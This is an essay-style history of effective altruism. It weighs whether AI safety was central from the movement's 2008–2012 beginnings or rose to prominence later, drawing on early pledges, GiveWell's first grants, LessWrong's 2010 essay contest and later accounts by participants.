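# Was AI safety a core concern of effective altruism from the start?

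## What effective altruism and AI safety are, and what the dispute is about

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others, and the movement of people who try to act on what they find. The movement took shape between about 2008 and 2012 in Oxford, in the United States and on a few internet forums. Its members give money away, often a tenth of their income, and many choose their careers by asking where they could do the most good. Much of the public first met the movement through its gifts to charities that hand out malaria nets and deworming pills. Members also work on farm animal welfare and on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing great harm. Some of the movement's leading organisations now put AI safety first. People who know the movement well disagree about whether that concern was there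 from the start or came later.

The usual definition of effective altruism does not settle the question, because it names no cause. The philosopher William MacAskill led the drafting of that definition for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. As he explains in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), effective altruists use evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then act on the answer. He divides this into an intellectual project (finding out what does the most good with a given amount of money or time) and a practical one (doing it). Neither part mentions poverty or AI, which are both *cause areas*, broad problems that a donor or worker might choose. The ideal is *cause neutrality*, which means choosing among cause areas by how much good one can do, regardless of what one cared about before. A movement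 with this ideal could start with one cause and end up with another.

MacAskill also says openly that he was engineering a concept. He wanted a definition that matched what the movement's leaders already thought they were doing and that people with many different moral views could find useful. The same essay lists bed nets, hens spared from cages and support for AI safety research as the movement's achievements of 2016. A definition written with all three in mind is weak evidence of what anyone meant in 2009.

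*AI alignment* is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In the 2000s, much AI safety work was called "friendly AI". An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Possible sources include dangerous AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and large asteroids. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017. Before that, people mostly spoke of reducing existential risk, so someone writing in 2010 could have held this view without using the word.

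People often hold these concerns together, but they can easily hold one without the others. A virologist may spend a career trying to prevent a pandemic that would end civilisation and think the talk about AI is silly. Someone else may expect dangerous AI within ten years and want it stopped for the sake of people alive now, while giving the far future no weight. A longtermist may care little about AI and work on political institutions, hoping that small improvements compound over centuries. Many effective altruists give to malaria charities and hold none of these views.

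Some people fear AI without considering the far future, and Scott Alexander recommended roughly that framing for talking to non-philosophers in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, and pointed out that on those numbers AI might kill a reader under fifty along with everyone they know. He also calculated that cutting the chance of an apocalypse by one in a million saves about 7,000 people in expectation, and that saving that many through the kind of charity effective altruists usually recommend would cost around $30 million. He concluded that anyone who can buy a bigger reduction for $30 million should prefer it, even without considering the far future. MacAskill replied under the post that this agreement between the long-term and near-term outlooks was fragile,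 since new money or new evidence could make their priorities diverge, though he too thought global catastrophes enormously important on near-term grounds alone.

An early post about asteroids, or about the vast number of people who might live in the future, therefore does not show that its author worried about AI. Someone could also have worried about AI early on without being a longtermist.

### The founding organisations

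The oldest organisation in this history is the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (2022), a memoir by early member Jacy Reese Anthis, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded it in 2000. It worked on AI and did not compare charities.

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which compares charities, in 2007. They worked in finance and belonged to a group of colleagues who wanted to give well but found that good data often did not exist. According to *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, other members of the group then paid for the two of them to do the research full time.

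Giving What We Can is a society whose members pledge a share of their income, and writers date it to either 2007 or 2009. Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) explains both dates. Toby Ord, then a philosophy graduate student at Oxford, launched it informally in 2007 on Felicifia, a website for discussing utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Ord and MacAskill relaunched it formally in 2009. Giving What We Can dates its launch to November 2009 and reports 64 members and $21 million in pledges within a year. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* puts the launch in December. The gap between 2007 and 2009 matters a little because the society began as one man's proposal, and by the later date a group of people had signed a pledge to give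 at least a tenth of their earnings to whoever could best use it against poverty in developing countries. *Giving What We Can*, a case study for the REF, the UK's national research assessment, is likewise subtitled "the Fight Against Poverty in the Developing World".

MacAskill and another Oxford student, Ben Todd, started 80,000 Hours in 2011 to advise people on careers. The name refers to the number of hours in a working life. It launched quietly in February as High Impact Careers, then properly in the autumn.

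In August 2011, the people running Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours decided to set up one charity over both, the Centre for Effective Altruism, because they wanted to pay staff. Seventeen people voted on its name that December, on the 3rd according to MacAskill and on the 5th according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*. The Centre's *Our history* gives 2011 as the founding year. Other writers give 2012, when the legal body was formed. Companies House's *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION (UK)*, the company register's entry for the Centre under its present legal name, dates its incorporation to 23 February 2012, and the Charity Commission's *Governance EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* dates its registration as a charity to 20 November 2012. Another page of the EA Forum wiki conflates the decision with the legal formation, saying the Centre was incorporated as a registered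 charity in 2011. The organisers had not meant the public to see much of the name, but it caught on.

### Why the start is hard to date

Effective altruism has no exact founding date. Its early members gradually noticed that they agreed, before they had a name for the movement. Jeff Kaufman (2023) gives the most careful answer by an early participant in *When Did EA Start?*. He writes that there was no effective altruism movement at the beginning of 2008, that there was one by 2012, and that no single event in between made the difference.

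Kaufman distinguishes the ideas of effective altruism from the community that later formed around them. His examples of the earlier ideas include a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the "astronomical waste" of delaying space settlement, Brian Tomasik's 2006 essay on earning a high salary in order to donate it, and the first GiveWell blog post, from December 2006. The phrase "effective altruism" also predates the community. A 2003 wiki entry was titled "EffectiveAltruism", and a note added in 2014 to Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* (2012) says that Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 of wanting to be "an effective altruist". But these were separate pieces by people who had not yet formed a community.

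What he looks for is a crowd, and he finds one forming in stages:

- During 2009 the discussions on Felicifia begin to feel like an early effective altruist community.
- In November 2009 the first thirty people join Giving What We Can. Kaufman does not fully count this, because the group was then specific to global poverty.
- In December 2010 Roko Mijic runs a contest for the best explanation of the shared ideas on LessWrong, a forum about rationality that Yudkowsky founded. Scott Alexander wins it with an essay on "efficient charity".
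- In November 2011 80,000 Hours launches, mostly to spread ideas already popular in Oxford and online.
- In March 2012 Kaufman himself writes that "there's a young movement", while asking what to call it.

He puts little weight on when organisations were founded, arguing that the oldest ones became part of effective altruism over time. His main example is the Singularity Institute, which in 2000 had no community around it and which nobody would have recognised as effective altruist.

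Anthis also places the beginning of effective altruism between 2008 and 2012. Others place it earlier. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a philosopher's review of a book of essays against effective altruism, places it in the mid-2000s, with GiveWell and Giving What We Can.

Whether AI was a concern from the start depends on when effective altruism is taken to have begun. If it began in 2000 with the Singularity Institute, or in 2003 with the wiki entry, which appeared on the site of a mailing list about the technological singularity, then AI was a concern before bed nets were. If it began with GiveWell and Giving What We Can, between 2007 and 2009, then the founding organisations were about charity evaluation and poverty. If it began in 2012, several strands had already mixed, so nearly everything the movement later cared about was there from the start.

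Kaufman's method is not quite neutral. He discounts Giving What We Can because it dealt only with poverty, which makes sense if cause neutrality is what distinguishes the movement. But anyone who dates effective altruism from when it included several causes will find several causes at its start, and a critic who dates it from the giving pledge will find a focus on poverty. It seems better to treat the start as a period of about four years and ask which part of it a given claim depends on.

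### Four questions that share a phrase

Even with the date agreed, "from the start" can mean several things. In the comments under Kaufman's post, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Singularity Institute, objected that the story of a recent "pivot to longtermism" was mostly wrong. He said the long-term future had been a major theme at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013 and, as he recalled, for some years before. Matthew Dahlhausen replied that nobody denied this. He said people were complaining that a concern once roughly equal to others had come to dominate funding and introductory material. Both could be right, because they were answering different questions, of which there are at least four.

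The claim that AI safety was *present* means only that some people in the early movement worried about AI. A few dated posts expressing that worry, by people who were also pledging money or organising meetings, would establish it, and it would be in doubt only if the early forums were generally silent about AI.

Here, AI safety counts as a *core* concern if the founders treated it as central to what they were building. A private interest that a founder pursued alongside the project is not enough. The relevant evidence is how founders ranked causes when they wrote to one another, where they donated and worked, and what they put into the plans for their organisations. Documents from the time count for more than later recollections, because everyone involved now has a side in the dispute. The answer also depends on who counts as a founder. Anthis counts four founding communities, including the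 Singularity Institute's, but hesitates to call anyone a founder. Including the Institute's staff would in itself tilt the answer towards yes.

Whether the concern was *public* depends on what newcomers were likely to see. The evidence includes old versions of home pages, handbooks, conference programmes, talks and press interviews. Prominence also matters, because most newcomers will never see a page five clicks deep, even though anyone can open it.

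Whether and when AI safety was *leading*, meaning first in money and attention, is mostly a matter of counting survey answers, donations, grants and jobs. The counts may disagree, because ordinary members, leaders and the largest funder could each have put AI first in a different year, or not at all.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. AI safety could have been a core concern without being a public one, as Gleiberman alleges. It could also have been public for years while most of the money went to fighting malaria.

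People care about the answers for two reasons, the first of which is trust. If the founders cared most about AI but recruited people by promoting bed nets, then members who gave money or chose careers on that understanding have a grievance, and outsiders have reason to doubt how the movement describes itself today. If the founders changed their minds openly, both groups have much less to complain about.

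The other reason is that the movement's history affects how seriously to take the danger from AI. John Maxwell, commenting under Kaufman's post, wrote that the movement began fairly cause-neutral and that, after long argument, longtermist causes "gradually emerged as the best". If so, the turn to AI is modest evidence that the danger deserves attention, because people with other starting points compared the options and changed their minds. Kaufman described a similar change in his own thinking. He had thought that future people mattered but that nobody could do much for them, and later came to see ways to help, though he allowed that he might be projecting his own case onto others. If the founders already thought the danger deserved attention, the turn is weaker evidence, because a group that begins with a conclusion and recruits people open to it will tend to reach that conclusion whether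 or not it is true.

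## The view that AI safety arrived late

Some critics of effective altruism, and some of its disappointed members, think the name has been used by two movements. They say the first was about malaria nets and giving away a tenth of one's income, and was later overshadowed by the second, which was about AI and the far future. Yarrow Bouchard's *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, states this view more plainly than any other recent version. Bouchard calls the movement before 2013, which was about global poverty, "EA 1.0", and the movement since 2017, which is much more about AI, longtermism and existential risk, "EA 2.0". Bouchard thinks EA 1.0 survives inside EA 2.0 and may even have grown, but that its share has fallen from all of effective altruism to perhaps half or less.

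Bouchard wants the labels because critics and defenders keep arguing about different things. For example, a critic complains that effective altruists have poor evidence that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) will arrive soon. A defender answers that GiveWell's research is rigorous, which may be true but doesn't address the complaint. Bouchard also alleges that a group called Leverage Research took over the movement. A commenter, Larks, replied that it did not and that the claim is not in the remark Bouchard cites.

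*The sad decline of effective altruism*, a longer essay on the Substack site Strange Cosmos, tells the same story as a memoir. Bouchard's forum profile links to Strange Cosmos and gives the same background, so the post and the essay are one person's account. She found Giving What We Can in the late 2000s as a Facebook group, while the society was still building its website, and was among the first to take the pledge. In the mid-2010s she helped run a university group whose main subject was still global poverty. Her account is good first-hand evidence of what an early member thought she was joining, but weaker evidence about the whole movement, because someone who arrives through a poverty society will mostly meet people who care about poverty.

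Daniel Frank's *EA 1.0 and EA 2.0* (2022) uses the same labels with different dates. Frank, who had been loosely involved for over a decade, dated EA 1.0 from 2011 to 2021 and EA 2.0 from 2022. His chart contrasts mosquito nets with AI, and demonstrable claims with claims that rest on speculative argument. Bouchard's second period begins five years before Frank's, and Bouchard leaves the years from 2013 to 2017 in neither period. Part of the gap arises because Frank sorted causes by public attention and was writing amid the publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Still, the turn was probably gradual if two people who both remember it date it so far apart.

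Frank's readers disagreed about whether the movement had changed at all. One, who became closely involved in 2013, called the change overstated and remembered learning about global catastrophic risks as an obvious, core part of the movement. Another replied that funding had grown for every cause but that global health's share had fallen a long way. This reader said that people are referring to that fall when they say the movement has changed.

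### The turn as the press told it

Journalists who noticed the movement in 2022 mostly learned of it through MacAskill's book and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of the movement's best-known donors. One reader of Frank's post thought the *New Yorker*'s profile of MacAskill that year implied that the era of bed nets was over, and pointed out that this was not true of the movement's funding.

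Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, published in 2023 after FTX had collapsed, makes the fullest case that AI safety arrived late. It traces the movement's start to Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, credits it with a large part in fighting malaria and parasitic worms, and complains that "new fixations", AI above all, have supplanted the older causes. The article also repeats what some long-standing members told a *New Yorker* reporter: AI did not move them emotionally as poverty did, but they were generally ready to defer to clever people who thought otherwise. Bankman-Fried told the same reporter that he had never had a "bed-nets phase", which implies that such a phase was normal for other people.

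The article's best evidence is a 2022 interview in which MacAskill, a founder of the movement, said that it had "absolutely evolved" and that he had himself become more longtermist. He was conceding a good part of the late-arrival view. But other facts in the article suggest an earlier date than the "recent years" it refers to. According to the article, the LessWrong community embraced effective altruism early on, and Elon Musk came to the movement's 2015 summit to sit on a panel about AI.

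### What the first organisations asked people to do

Documents from the first years of Giving What We Can and GiveWell contain little about AI, so the view that AI safety arrived late doesn't have to rest on anyone's memory.

In July 2011, the Giving What We Can pledge committed members to give money for one purpose, "to fight poverty in developing countries". Members who gave that money to an AI institute would have struggled to argue that they had kept the pledge.

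GiveWell's *Year 1*, a review covering April 2007 to April 2008, describes how the organisation chose its first recommendations. It went through the tax filings of 3,502 charities, invited 248 to apply for grants of $25,000 to $40,000, and received 136 applications across five causes:

- saving lives in Africa, won by Population Services International, which distributed condoms and bed nets
- global poverty, won by the microlender Opportunity International
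- early childhood care, won by the Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit low-income mothers
- school education, won by a network of American charter schools, the Knowledge is Power Program
- employment assistance in New York City, won by the HOPE Program

An early GiveWell list of top charities has four organizations on it, two working abroad and two in the United States. None of them deals with AI or human extinction.

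These lists support the late-arrival view, though not quite as Bouchard states it. Three of GiveWell's five causes were American, and in the one called "global poverty" GiveWell found no organisation it could be truly confident in. In 2007 GiveWell had a way of comparing charities but had not yet decided to focus on the world's poorest people.

The method also made it unlikely that an AI charity would win. GiveWell used its grants to get charities to share evidence of their programmes' results, and it was most impressed by academic evaluations with a proper comparison group. An institute trying to prevent an unprecedented disaster could not provide such evidence. The lists are therefore sound evidence of what GiveWell recommended to donors, but much weaker evidence of what its founders or readers thought about AI.

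### How and why the pledge widened

Giving What We Can changed its pledge twice in 2014. The first change, made between February and June, replaced "fight poverty" with "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come", apparently without public discussion. Under the new wording, donors could now give to charities that save lives without making anyone richer, and to work on existential risk if they thought the benefits to people in developing countries alone justified it.

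The second change was the controversial one. On 22 October 2014 Michelle Hutchinson asked, in *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?*, whether the society should remove developing countries from the pledge altogether and have members give to whoever could best "improve the lives of others". Her main reason was that MacAskill and Singer each had a book on effective altruism coming out within a year, and the society wanted newcomers to find one standard thing to do, whatever cause they preferred. She thought separate pledges for separate causes would split the movement and would be awkward for anyone who later changed their mind about what did the most good. According to *The importance of GWWC cohort data*, widening the pledge was also one of the changes meant to speed up membership growth, which people had worried was too slow.

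Hutchinson promised that the society would continue to evaluate only poverty charities and that its website and events would still focus on extreme poverty. One member's objection got more votes than her post. The member argued that practically every morally serious person agrees that helping the desperately poor is good, whereas animal welfare and existential risk have much less common-sense appeal. The member feared that the fight against poverty would remain only as a façade, kept up by insiders who no longer considered it the society's most important work. Hutchinson replied that members who gave to other causes still cared deeply about poverty. In the discussion under *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?*, she said that the members who had answered her earlier request for views were about evenly split. The society adopted the new wording by early January 2015.

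Hutchinson's post suggests that AI was not first admitted on that date. She expected the change to make little difference to people worried about the future, because the pledge already covered people not yet born. Some members already believed that the best way to help humanity, including people in poor countries, was to prevent future catastrophes. The second change most benefited donors to animal charities.

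### Peter Singer and the two books of 2015

In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality," the moral philosopher Peter Singer compares ignoring distant poverty to walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Bouchard considers Singer's 2009 book *The Life You Can Save*, which argues for doing much more about global poverty, the definitive early book on effective altruism. Bouchard also thinks Singer's 2013 talk, *The why and how of effective altruism*, sums up the movement as it then was. The talk has had more than two million views on the TED website, so it must have introduced many people to effective altruism. When it came out, *Peter Singer*, a post on Giving What We Can's site, directed anyone the talk had inspired to the society's recommended charities and its pledge, which was then still about poverty.

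Singer gave the talk in March 2013. That August he published an essay with Beckstead and Wage, *Preventing human extinction* (2013). It opens with asteroids, and an extract posted on LessWrong puts the odds of an extinction-sized impact this century at about one in a million. The extract then names other threats: engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies". The last could include AI, though the list does not name it. Singer, the philosopher on whom the late-arrival view relies most, was therefore writing about extinction for effective altruists within five months of his poverty talk and two years before his book on the movement.

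That book, *The Most Good You Can Do*, appeared in the same year as MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, and Rubenstein reviewed the two together in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (2016). She says both were meant to introduce the movement to educated lay readers, and the arguments she reports from them are nearly all about poverty and health. MacAskill calculates that the $50,000 it takes to train one guide dog in the United States could pay for surgery to prevent blindness in five hundred people in a poor country. He puts the cost of saving a life in the developing world at $3,400. Rubenstein identifies two founding moments for the movement, the creation of Giving What We Can and of GiveWell, and neither had anything to do with AI.

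She does mention AI once. She writes that most of the organisations effective altruists favour deal with problems such as severe poverty, but that some members support "more exotic causes", including slowing human ageing, deflecting asteroids and preventing the "robot apocalypse". She took the last phrase from the title of Amia Srinivasan's 2015 review of *Doing Good Better* in the *London Review of Books*. Evidently an academic could still treat AI as a curiosity a year after a critic had put it in the headline of a review of MacAskill's book.

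Singer discusses AI in his book's last chapter, which is about extinction. Two pages of collected quotations, *Peter Singer* and *friendly AI*, reproduce a passage from page 176. In it, Singer observes that the evolution of human intelligence was bad for chimpanzees but good for humans, and may turn out to have been good overall. He argues that if another conscious, intelligent form of life replaced humanity, that would not in itself be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even if machines killed every living human, those deaths would be a very small part of the loss that Bostrom and the philosopher Derek Parfit describe when they write about extinction, because most of that loss is the valuable lives that would never exist. Singer concludes that whether AI will promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings matters more than whether it will be friendly to humans.

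Singer must have followed the debate about friendly AI fairly closely to write that passage, which is strange to find in a book from a movement that supposedly had no interest in the subject. But he did not go on to put AI first. In 2019 Oxford Political Review's *Is AI safety rather speculative long-termism* quoted him as saying that the chances of such disasters are "relatively small", and that it is hard to weigh them against a high probability of helping actual people. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), he wrote that treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern was obviously dangerous, because present problems can shrink to almost nothing next to it. His case fits the late-arrival view rather well, since he knew the argument about AI early and discussed it in the book's last chapter, but stayed with poverty and animals while much of the movement turned to other causes.

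### Absent, or only marginal

Most versions of this history conflate two claims. The stronger is that AI was absent from early effective altruism, and Bouchard comes close to this by estimating that EA 1.0 was once the whole movement. The weaker is that AI was present but marginal to the movement most people joined.

Judging by Singer's essay and Hutchinson's post, the strong claim is false for 2013 and 2014. Earlier evidence also counts against it. One of Frank's readers quotes a comment from around 2012 saying that 34% of 80,000 Hours members surveyed planned to give to work on existential risk, though not necessarily on AI. The Oxford founders were also close to such ideas. Bouchard's own essay points out that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, at the same university, held a yearly conference on global catastrophic risks from 2008 to 2010.

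The weaker claim holds up much better. Giving What We Can had 644 members in October 2014, and the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, ranked 42nd of 43 charities by the amount members had given. The ranking is limited evidence, since a society that asks people to fight poverty will attract people who give to poverty charities. But it is consistent with GiveWell's lists, Rubenstein's view from outside the movement and Bouchard's memory of a student group. The movement's leaders still talk this way. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill describes people who want to go back to "classic" cause areas, giving global health and animal welfare as examples.

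People who think AI was central all along reply that most of this evidence comes from material for beginners: books for lay readers, a TED talk and the front page of a pledge society. A movement, they argue, naturally shows beginners its least controversial side. Some hostile critics agree. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* calls the sensible-sounding part of effective altruism the face the movement "likes to show". Rubenstein, who had no stake in this argument, warned that the movement's blogs and websites had already moved beyond some of the ideas in the two books.

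Hutchinson's post gives the reply some support. She wrote that the society's staff had once assumed the broad idea of effective altruism would be "entirely unappealing" to the public, and that poverty gave them a concrete and motivating focus. So they chose poverty partly because it would appeal to people. This makes the reply fairly strong against the evidence from the talk and the two books. It is weaker against the pledge, which was a promise for a whole working life, and against GiveWell's first grants, which paid out real money. It also doesn't answer the weaker claim, which is about what people joined, because most of them can only have joined what they could see.

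People saw effective altruism differently depending on how they came to it. In the 2014 discussion of the pledge, one commenter said the movement had always seemed broad to them, with LessWrong and MIRI already big before Giving What We Can "slotted in" as the poverty organisation. The person they were answering, who had come from global health and development economics, replied that for a long time they had not really known what LessWrong or MIRI were.

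## The view that AI safety came in with a founding community

The commenter who remembered Giving What We Can slotting in beside LessWrong and MIRI had joined a very different movement from Bouchard's. On this person's view, nobody had to bring AI safety into effective altruism later, because some of the people who made the movement already cared about it. Anthis gives this history with the most names and dates. He describes effective altruism as the convergence, between 2008 and 2012, of at least four communities:

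- the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, which Anthis dates to 2000 and 2006 and credits to Yudkowsky and others
- GiveWell (2007) and Good Ventures (2011), the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose partnership became the funder Open Philanthropy
- Felicifia, which began as Seth Baum's blog and which Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper turned into a public forum in 2008
- the Oxford groups around MacAskill and Ord: Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism

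The history on the EA Forum also lists communities interested in rationality among the movement's precursors. Of the organisations Anthis names, only the Singularity Institute existed because of AI.

Anthis calls the four communities distinct but overlapping, and the overlap is the strongest part of the case for this view. He names sixteen Felicifia users, himself included, who stayed in the movement after 2012. MacAskill's *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (2014) lists the seventeen people who voted on the Centre's name in December 2011. Four of them (MacAskill, Ord, Holly Morgan and Tom Ash) are also among the Felicifia users Anthis names. Two other voters, Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage, co-wrote the 2013 essay about extinction with Singer.

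Beckstead also had ties to the AI side. In late 2010 he was writing a thesis that compared ordinary charity with reducing existential risk. He later met with Louie Helm and a colleague from the Singularity Institute to find a cheaper way of getting its research papers written. *Is community-collaborative article production possible?* describes their plan, in which the Institute would pay someone to search the literature and then hold a contest on LessWrong for the finished article.

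LessWrong had contact with GiveWell by early 2009, when Anna Salamon explained GiveWell to Yudkowsky in a LessWrong comment. John Maxwell linked to the comment under Kaufman's post as a sign of how early the discussion began. It is also a sign of how separate the groups still were, since LessWrong's founder needed someone to tell him about GiveWell.

Shared members don't prove a shared interest in AI. Felicifia was for utilitarians. When Anthis asked there in January 2010 which careers were best for a high schooler like him, the answers were to earn money to donate, to do useful work directly, or to build the movement. Neither Yudkowsky nor GiveWell's two founders appear on MacAskill's list of voters.

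### Who used the name first

The earliest known use of the name "effective altruism" comes from people interested in AI. In January 2003 a contributor called Anand wrote the "EffectiveAltruism" entry on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity. This is the idea that machines smarter than people could transform the world very quickly. Anand argued that a donor with $1,000 for an AIDS foundation should put the money to another use if they knew it would do much greater and more lasting good, even if it was less emotionally satisfying. Anand said the best-known example of such a use was work on the singularity.

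MacAskill later argued in much the same way about guide dogs and operations to prevent blindness. Years before GiveWell existed, Anand was comparing causes by how much good they do, and he ranked AI first. But working towards the singularity is different from making AI safe, and the entry doesn't mention danger. There is also no sign that anyone in Oxford had read it. It became part of the movement's history only because a Reddit user found it after MacAskill had published his account.

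Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" in a 2007 post about scope insensitivity, people's tendency to care hardly any more about a large number of victims than about a small one, so he was writing about altruism in general. A commenter on MacAskill's history complained that it was unfair to MIRI, arguing that Ord and others at the Centre had read LessWrong, so it was a stretch to say that they had even reinvented the term independently. In a reply that is plainly his, Yudkowsky wrote that there are only so many things one can call the idea, and that he would be more surprised if Ord had remembered the phrase than if Ord had forgotten it. He was proud of having used it once, but thought that calling him its inventor might give him "too much credit".

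The emails MacAskill found support Yudkowsky. The organisers listed nine words for a kind of person, from "do-gooder" to "benetarian", and nine ways to describe one, from "hardcore" to "evidence-based". They combined such words into a shortlist of fifteen names, including the Rational Altruist Community and the Big Visions Network. People combining words this way could easily arrive at "effective altruism" without having seen it before. GiveWell used "rational altruism" for a while.

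Something similar happened with a well-known framework that effective altruists often use to judge a cause by its importance, tractability (how easily people can make progress on it) and neglectedness. Karnofsky wrote about it in 2012, but Edward Miller had proposed "Utility, Attainability, and Obscurity" on Felicifia about four years earlier. Pablo Stafforini, an avid reader of that forum, could not recall seeing Miller's version, and he thought it 90% unlikely that Karnofsky had. People in these circles evidently had the same ideas more than once without passing them on. The early uses of the name therefore show that people interested in AI were thinking along these lines, but they're poor evidence that those people shaped what the Oxford groups built.

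### The contest of December 2010

The LessWrong contest is better evidence, because it was a joint effort and its entrants were free to write about AI. Roko Mijic wanted an article to send to a friend, a management consultant who was thinking of going into eco-tourism to do good. He asked for fewer than 1,800 words and no LessWrong jargon, and another user put up $100. The article had to explain that charity should aim to do the most expected good per dollar, that ranking charities by overheads is silly, and that it is usually better to earn a high salary and donate than to work for a charity. Mijic did not ask entrants to recommend any particular cause.

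Scott Alexander shared the prize, though Kaufman remembers him as the winner. Roko (2010) declared Alexander's entry and one other joint winners on 12 December, in *$100 for the best article on efficient charty*. Alexander compares a donor to an Arctic explorer who cannot afford everything in the shop and will die if he buys the wrong things. He points out that 11,000 people gave £550,000 to keep a painting in a British museum, and estimates that the same money spent on sanitation in African villages would have saved about 1,200 lives. He sends his readers to GiveWell. He does not mention extinction or dangerous AI, and the closest he comes is asking whether a new supercomputer that sped up medical research might do more good than treating malaria.

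The other winner was Jonah Sinick's *Efficient Charity* (2010). Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, calculated that the Make-A-Wish Foundation spent an average of $15,134 on each sick child's wish. VillageReach, which improved vaccine delivery in Mozambique, saved an infant's life for about $545, so one wish cost as much as saving 27 infants. The essay gives half a sentence to the long-term survival of humanity, although it draws on all four of Anthis's communities: GiveWell's research, Giving What We Can's pledge, Tomasik's essay on earning to donate, and an essay by Yudkowsky on separating gifts that feel good from gifts that do good.

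A third entrant did promote the AI cause. Louie Helm, the Singularity Institute's volunteer coordinator, submitted a twelve-point guide to saving the world, which included several links to the Institute and did not win. One reader said it came across as an advertisement. The reader knew that many people on LessWrong thought one should earn as much as possible and give it to the Institute, but wanted them to argue for that openly, in posts with clear titles. Helm accepted the criticism of one link, removed others and redirected one to Sinick's entry.

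In the comments under Sinick's entry, LessWrong users argued about whether he had picked the wrong subject. One wrote that anyone really trying to be efficient should spend their next dollar on reducing existential risk or improving the species in the long term, and that nothing else came close. Another agreed but thought newcomers would first need to understand the problems with valuing the future less than the present, and how to weigh very uncertain outcomes, so efficient charity was a good place to start. A third just wanted "a nice simple case to get people started on". Someone suggested ending the article with a link to a careers network for existential risk, but was told that its website had very little on it and that somebody should write a separate essay on existential risk for beginners.

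Sinick partly agreed with his critics. He told one of them that he supported GiveWell's charities because this strengthened a culture of effective giving, which he expected to lower existential risk in the long run. Another commenter reported conversations with senior people at organisations like GiveWell and Giving What We Can who wanted to build a good reputation through work on poverty and then use it to address existential risk. The commenter named nobody, so this is hearsay, though it dates from 2010.

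The contest is evidence against the claim that nobody in the early movement cared about existential risk. People on LessWrong were helping to write the movement's first introductions, and several of them thought reducing existential risk was the best use of money. They usually said "existential risk" and not "AI", but the charity they had in mind was often the Singularity Institute. Yet they chose to show outsiders vaccines and bed nets, and that was the part that lasted. LessWrong's most successful introduction to effective altruism was Alexander's essay, which was about saving lives from malaria, diarrhoea and tuberculosis. In *$250 donation for best EA intro essay* (2016), tyleralterman, who was working on a new front page for the Centre for Effective Altruism, called it "now-classic" and offered a prize for another essay that might become the best general introduction to the movement.

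### Muehlhauser's argument and the replies to it

In a January 2023 comment, Luke Muehlhauser uses this kind of history to argue that the story of a recent "pivot to longtermism" is mostly wrong, or at least that the change was "more partial and gradual" than people often make out. He says that effective altruism has four main strands, all of which were major themes from fairly early on: helping people alive now, mostly in the developing world; animal welfare; the long-term future; and "meta", the work of building the movement itself.

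The second version is easier to defend by a wide margin, and it fits much of what Bouchard and Frank say, since they disagree by five years about when the new movement began. For the first version, Muehlhauser relies on the programme of the 2013 summit and his memory of the few years before it. Kaufman, replying to Maxwell in the same discussion, said the summit "just wasn't early enough" to help date the start of the movement. Anthis also dates the end of the four communities' convergence to 2012. Muehlhauser's memory has the opposite problem to Bouchard's, because a former head of the Singularity Institute would mostly remember people who talked about AI.

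Maxwell supplied earlier evidence from the charity evaluators. In 2012 Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, wrote that reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those that might cause human extinction, was "a relatively high-potential cause" and was on the agenda of GiveWell Labs, GiveWell's project for looking beyond its usual charities. He was by then at least willing to consider existential risk, although putting a cause on an agenda falls far short of recommending that people give to it.

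The best contemporary evidence against Muehlhauser is a list Kaufman made in March 2012, when he asked what to call the young movement. He named six groups or sites that belonged to it, including GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, but left out LessWrong and the Singularity Institute. He was leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving" as a name, so he may have been thinking about charity and not about rationality forums. Still, he left LessWrong out little more than a year after its contest, which in 2023 he counted among the movement's early milestones.

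Kaufman also objects, in his later post, that the Singularity Institute grew into effective altruism and did not start there. He compares it to Animal Charity Evaluators, which could date itself to 2010 by counting an earlier organisation it grew out of, but doesn't because that organisation had a rather different focus. This seems right, so the Institute's seven-year head start on GiveWell proves very little. But the objection doesn't exclude the Institute from the movement's early history. By the end of 2010 one of its staff was entering a contest to explain efficient charity, and Anthis's account requires only that the Institute was involved between 2008 and 2012.

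Matthew Dahlhausen accepted most of Muehlhauser's history. He replied that people object to the later dominance of these concerns, not to their early presence, and wrote that the concerns had once existed "relatively equally" with other causes.

Dahlhausen was a little too generous. Bouchard does come close to denying that the concern was there, and by saying "relatively equally" Dahlhausen concedes more than the evidence from Giving What We Can supports. By 2014 its members had given less to MIRI than to nearly every other charity on the list. But he was right on the main point that a list of early themes cannot show there was no pivot, because a movement can keep the same four themes for fifteen years while most of its money moves from one to another.

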